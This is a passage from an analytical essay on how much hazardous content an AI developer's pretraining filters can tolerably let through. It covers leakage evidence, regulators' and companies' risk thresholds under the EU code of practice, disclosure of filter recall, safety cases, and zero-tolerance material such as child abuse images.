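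Some evidence suggests that even a small amount of leakage can teach a model what the filter was meant to remove. In Shilov and colleagues' bilingual experiment, a model learned Spanish from the small share of stories that the filter missed. In *DETER*, the largest filtered model matched an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers after training on only about 100 documents' worth of them. Threshold C misses the same number of documents, but the comparison overstates the danger because the model in *DETER* trained on those papers all together after pretraining, whereas missed documents are scattered through the corpus.

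Rathi and Radford's results suggest the opposite, since their filter worked better as models grew. But they filtered out medical content, and their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

The sceptics are right that no permanent number can be justified, because a developer has no basis for saying that 100 missed documents will be acceptable in every model trained on the same corpus. Their argument is weaker against a limit for one model of a stated size, because the developer can test that limit before release and abandon it if the test goes badly. Refusing to state a limit also doesn't reduce leakage. A developer at threshold B trains on 500 hazardous documents with or without a stated limit, and stating one gives outsiders something to challenge.

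An experiment could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could remove a harmless proxy domain completely from the training data, put back 10, 100 or 1,000 documents, and train models of several sizes on each version. If larger models needed fewer documents to regain the ability, developers would have to tighten their limits with each generation. If they needed the same number or more, developers could justify keeping an old limit for a larger model. The experiment would measure a trend that is now a guess, though only for the proxy domain.

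### What rules require and developers disclose

A developer that sets its own limit benefits from a loose one. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define tolerable risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation the federal regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI largely lets developers choose what level of risk is acceptable. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models. Signatories must describe how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable and justify the method. For the main risks, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one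 that the model has not reached, and they may add estimates of risk.

They must also leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that someone gets around or switches off. A developer who relies on a filter could do this by assuming the highest plausible leakage, which in the example above is the upper end of the audit's range rather than its best estimate.

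The code lists filtering training data first among possible safeguards but sets no minimum recall or maximum leakage. Before putting a model on the market, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the remaining risk, describes the limits of each safeguard, and names foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. A leakage statement with the six parts above would fit well in this report, since a change in model size or release plan is one of those conditions. But these requirements do not oblige a developer to include one.

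Companies' frameworks are often vaguer. Ziosi and colleagues find that many leave out the safety margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because the company promised an "acceptable" level of risk without defining it. The evaluators wanted a maximum level of risk, ideally stated in terms of probability and severity.

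Some developers have started to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators introduced them for nuclear power in 1965. Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use safety cases for specific risks, and that methods for advanced AI are still immature. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have published an outline of a safety case based on a model's inability to help with cyberattacks, which again makes capability the test. In their own example, which concerns weapons knowledge, Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some hazardous text will stay in the corpus, but they go on to refusal training without addressing how much will remain.

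The documents accompanying recent models give little information about filter errors. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss names the subjects it filtered, and its paper on worst-case risks gives the filter's origin. In its November 2026 report on Beam, Reflection describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and promises that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". Neither company gives its filter's recall or a limit on leakage in these documents, and the EU code does not call for either figure.

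Researchers have been more open. O'Brien and colleagues published their filter's design and test results, including the keyword list's 98% recall. As an earlier section explained, their test could not detect hazardous web pages that the list missed, so the recall figure does not bound the leakage. They also did not set a limit on acceptable leakage.

A company may have good reasons for secrecy, since an exact list of what the filter misses would help attackers and a low recall could invite lawsuits. Neither is a strong reason to withhold a single figure, such as "at most 5 per million, with 95% confidence", and the company could show the details to a regulator privately.

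### Material with a limit of zero

For some material, the law sets the acceptable level at zero. Many countries make it a crime to knowingly possess images of child sexual abuse, and a company may not keep any for training. A developer who finds one cannot argue that it is within a tolerated rate.

The acceptable level of leakage for abuse images is zero because each one harms the child it shows whenever someone copies or views it, whether or not a model learns from it. Abuse images also have no legitimate value as training data to weigh against that harm. In the weapons case, a virology paper in a training corpus does harm only if the model passes on something useful to an attacker, and the same paper may be lawfully available in a university library.

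A developer aiming for zero leakage still has to choose a threshold. Digital fingerprints can identify copies of illegal images known to investigators with very few mistakes, but new images need a classifier, which gives scores. A low threshold would also remove family photographs and medical pictures, and only discarding every image would guarantee that no illegal ones got through. The law specifies what the developer must do with an illegal image it finds, but not how many innocent pictures to discard to catch one more. That decision still requires a cost ratio, although a very high one.

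A random sample also can't prove that the target has been met. If one prohibited item remained among 92 million, reviewers would have to examine 95% of them (about 87 million) for a 95% chance of finding it. The check is even harder for abuse images, because the developer can't just give them to ordinary reviewers.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups weapons protocols with abuse material and suggests that developers share pretraining filters for both, since no developer benefits from having such content in a corpus. This reasoning is persuasive for explicit instructions to build a biological weapon. A developer could set a target of zero for those, remove every one it finds, and accept a very low threshold for a classifier trained to recognise them. The reasoning is much less persuasive for the far larger body of papers on how viruses spread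 and change. Vaccine researchers need those papers, so the developer would still have to state a limit above zero for them.
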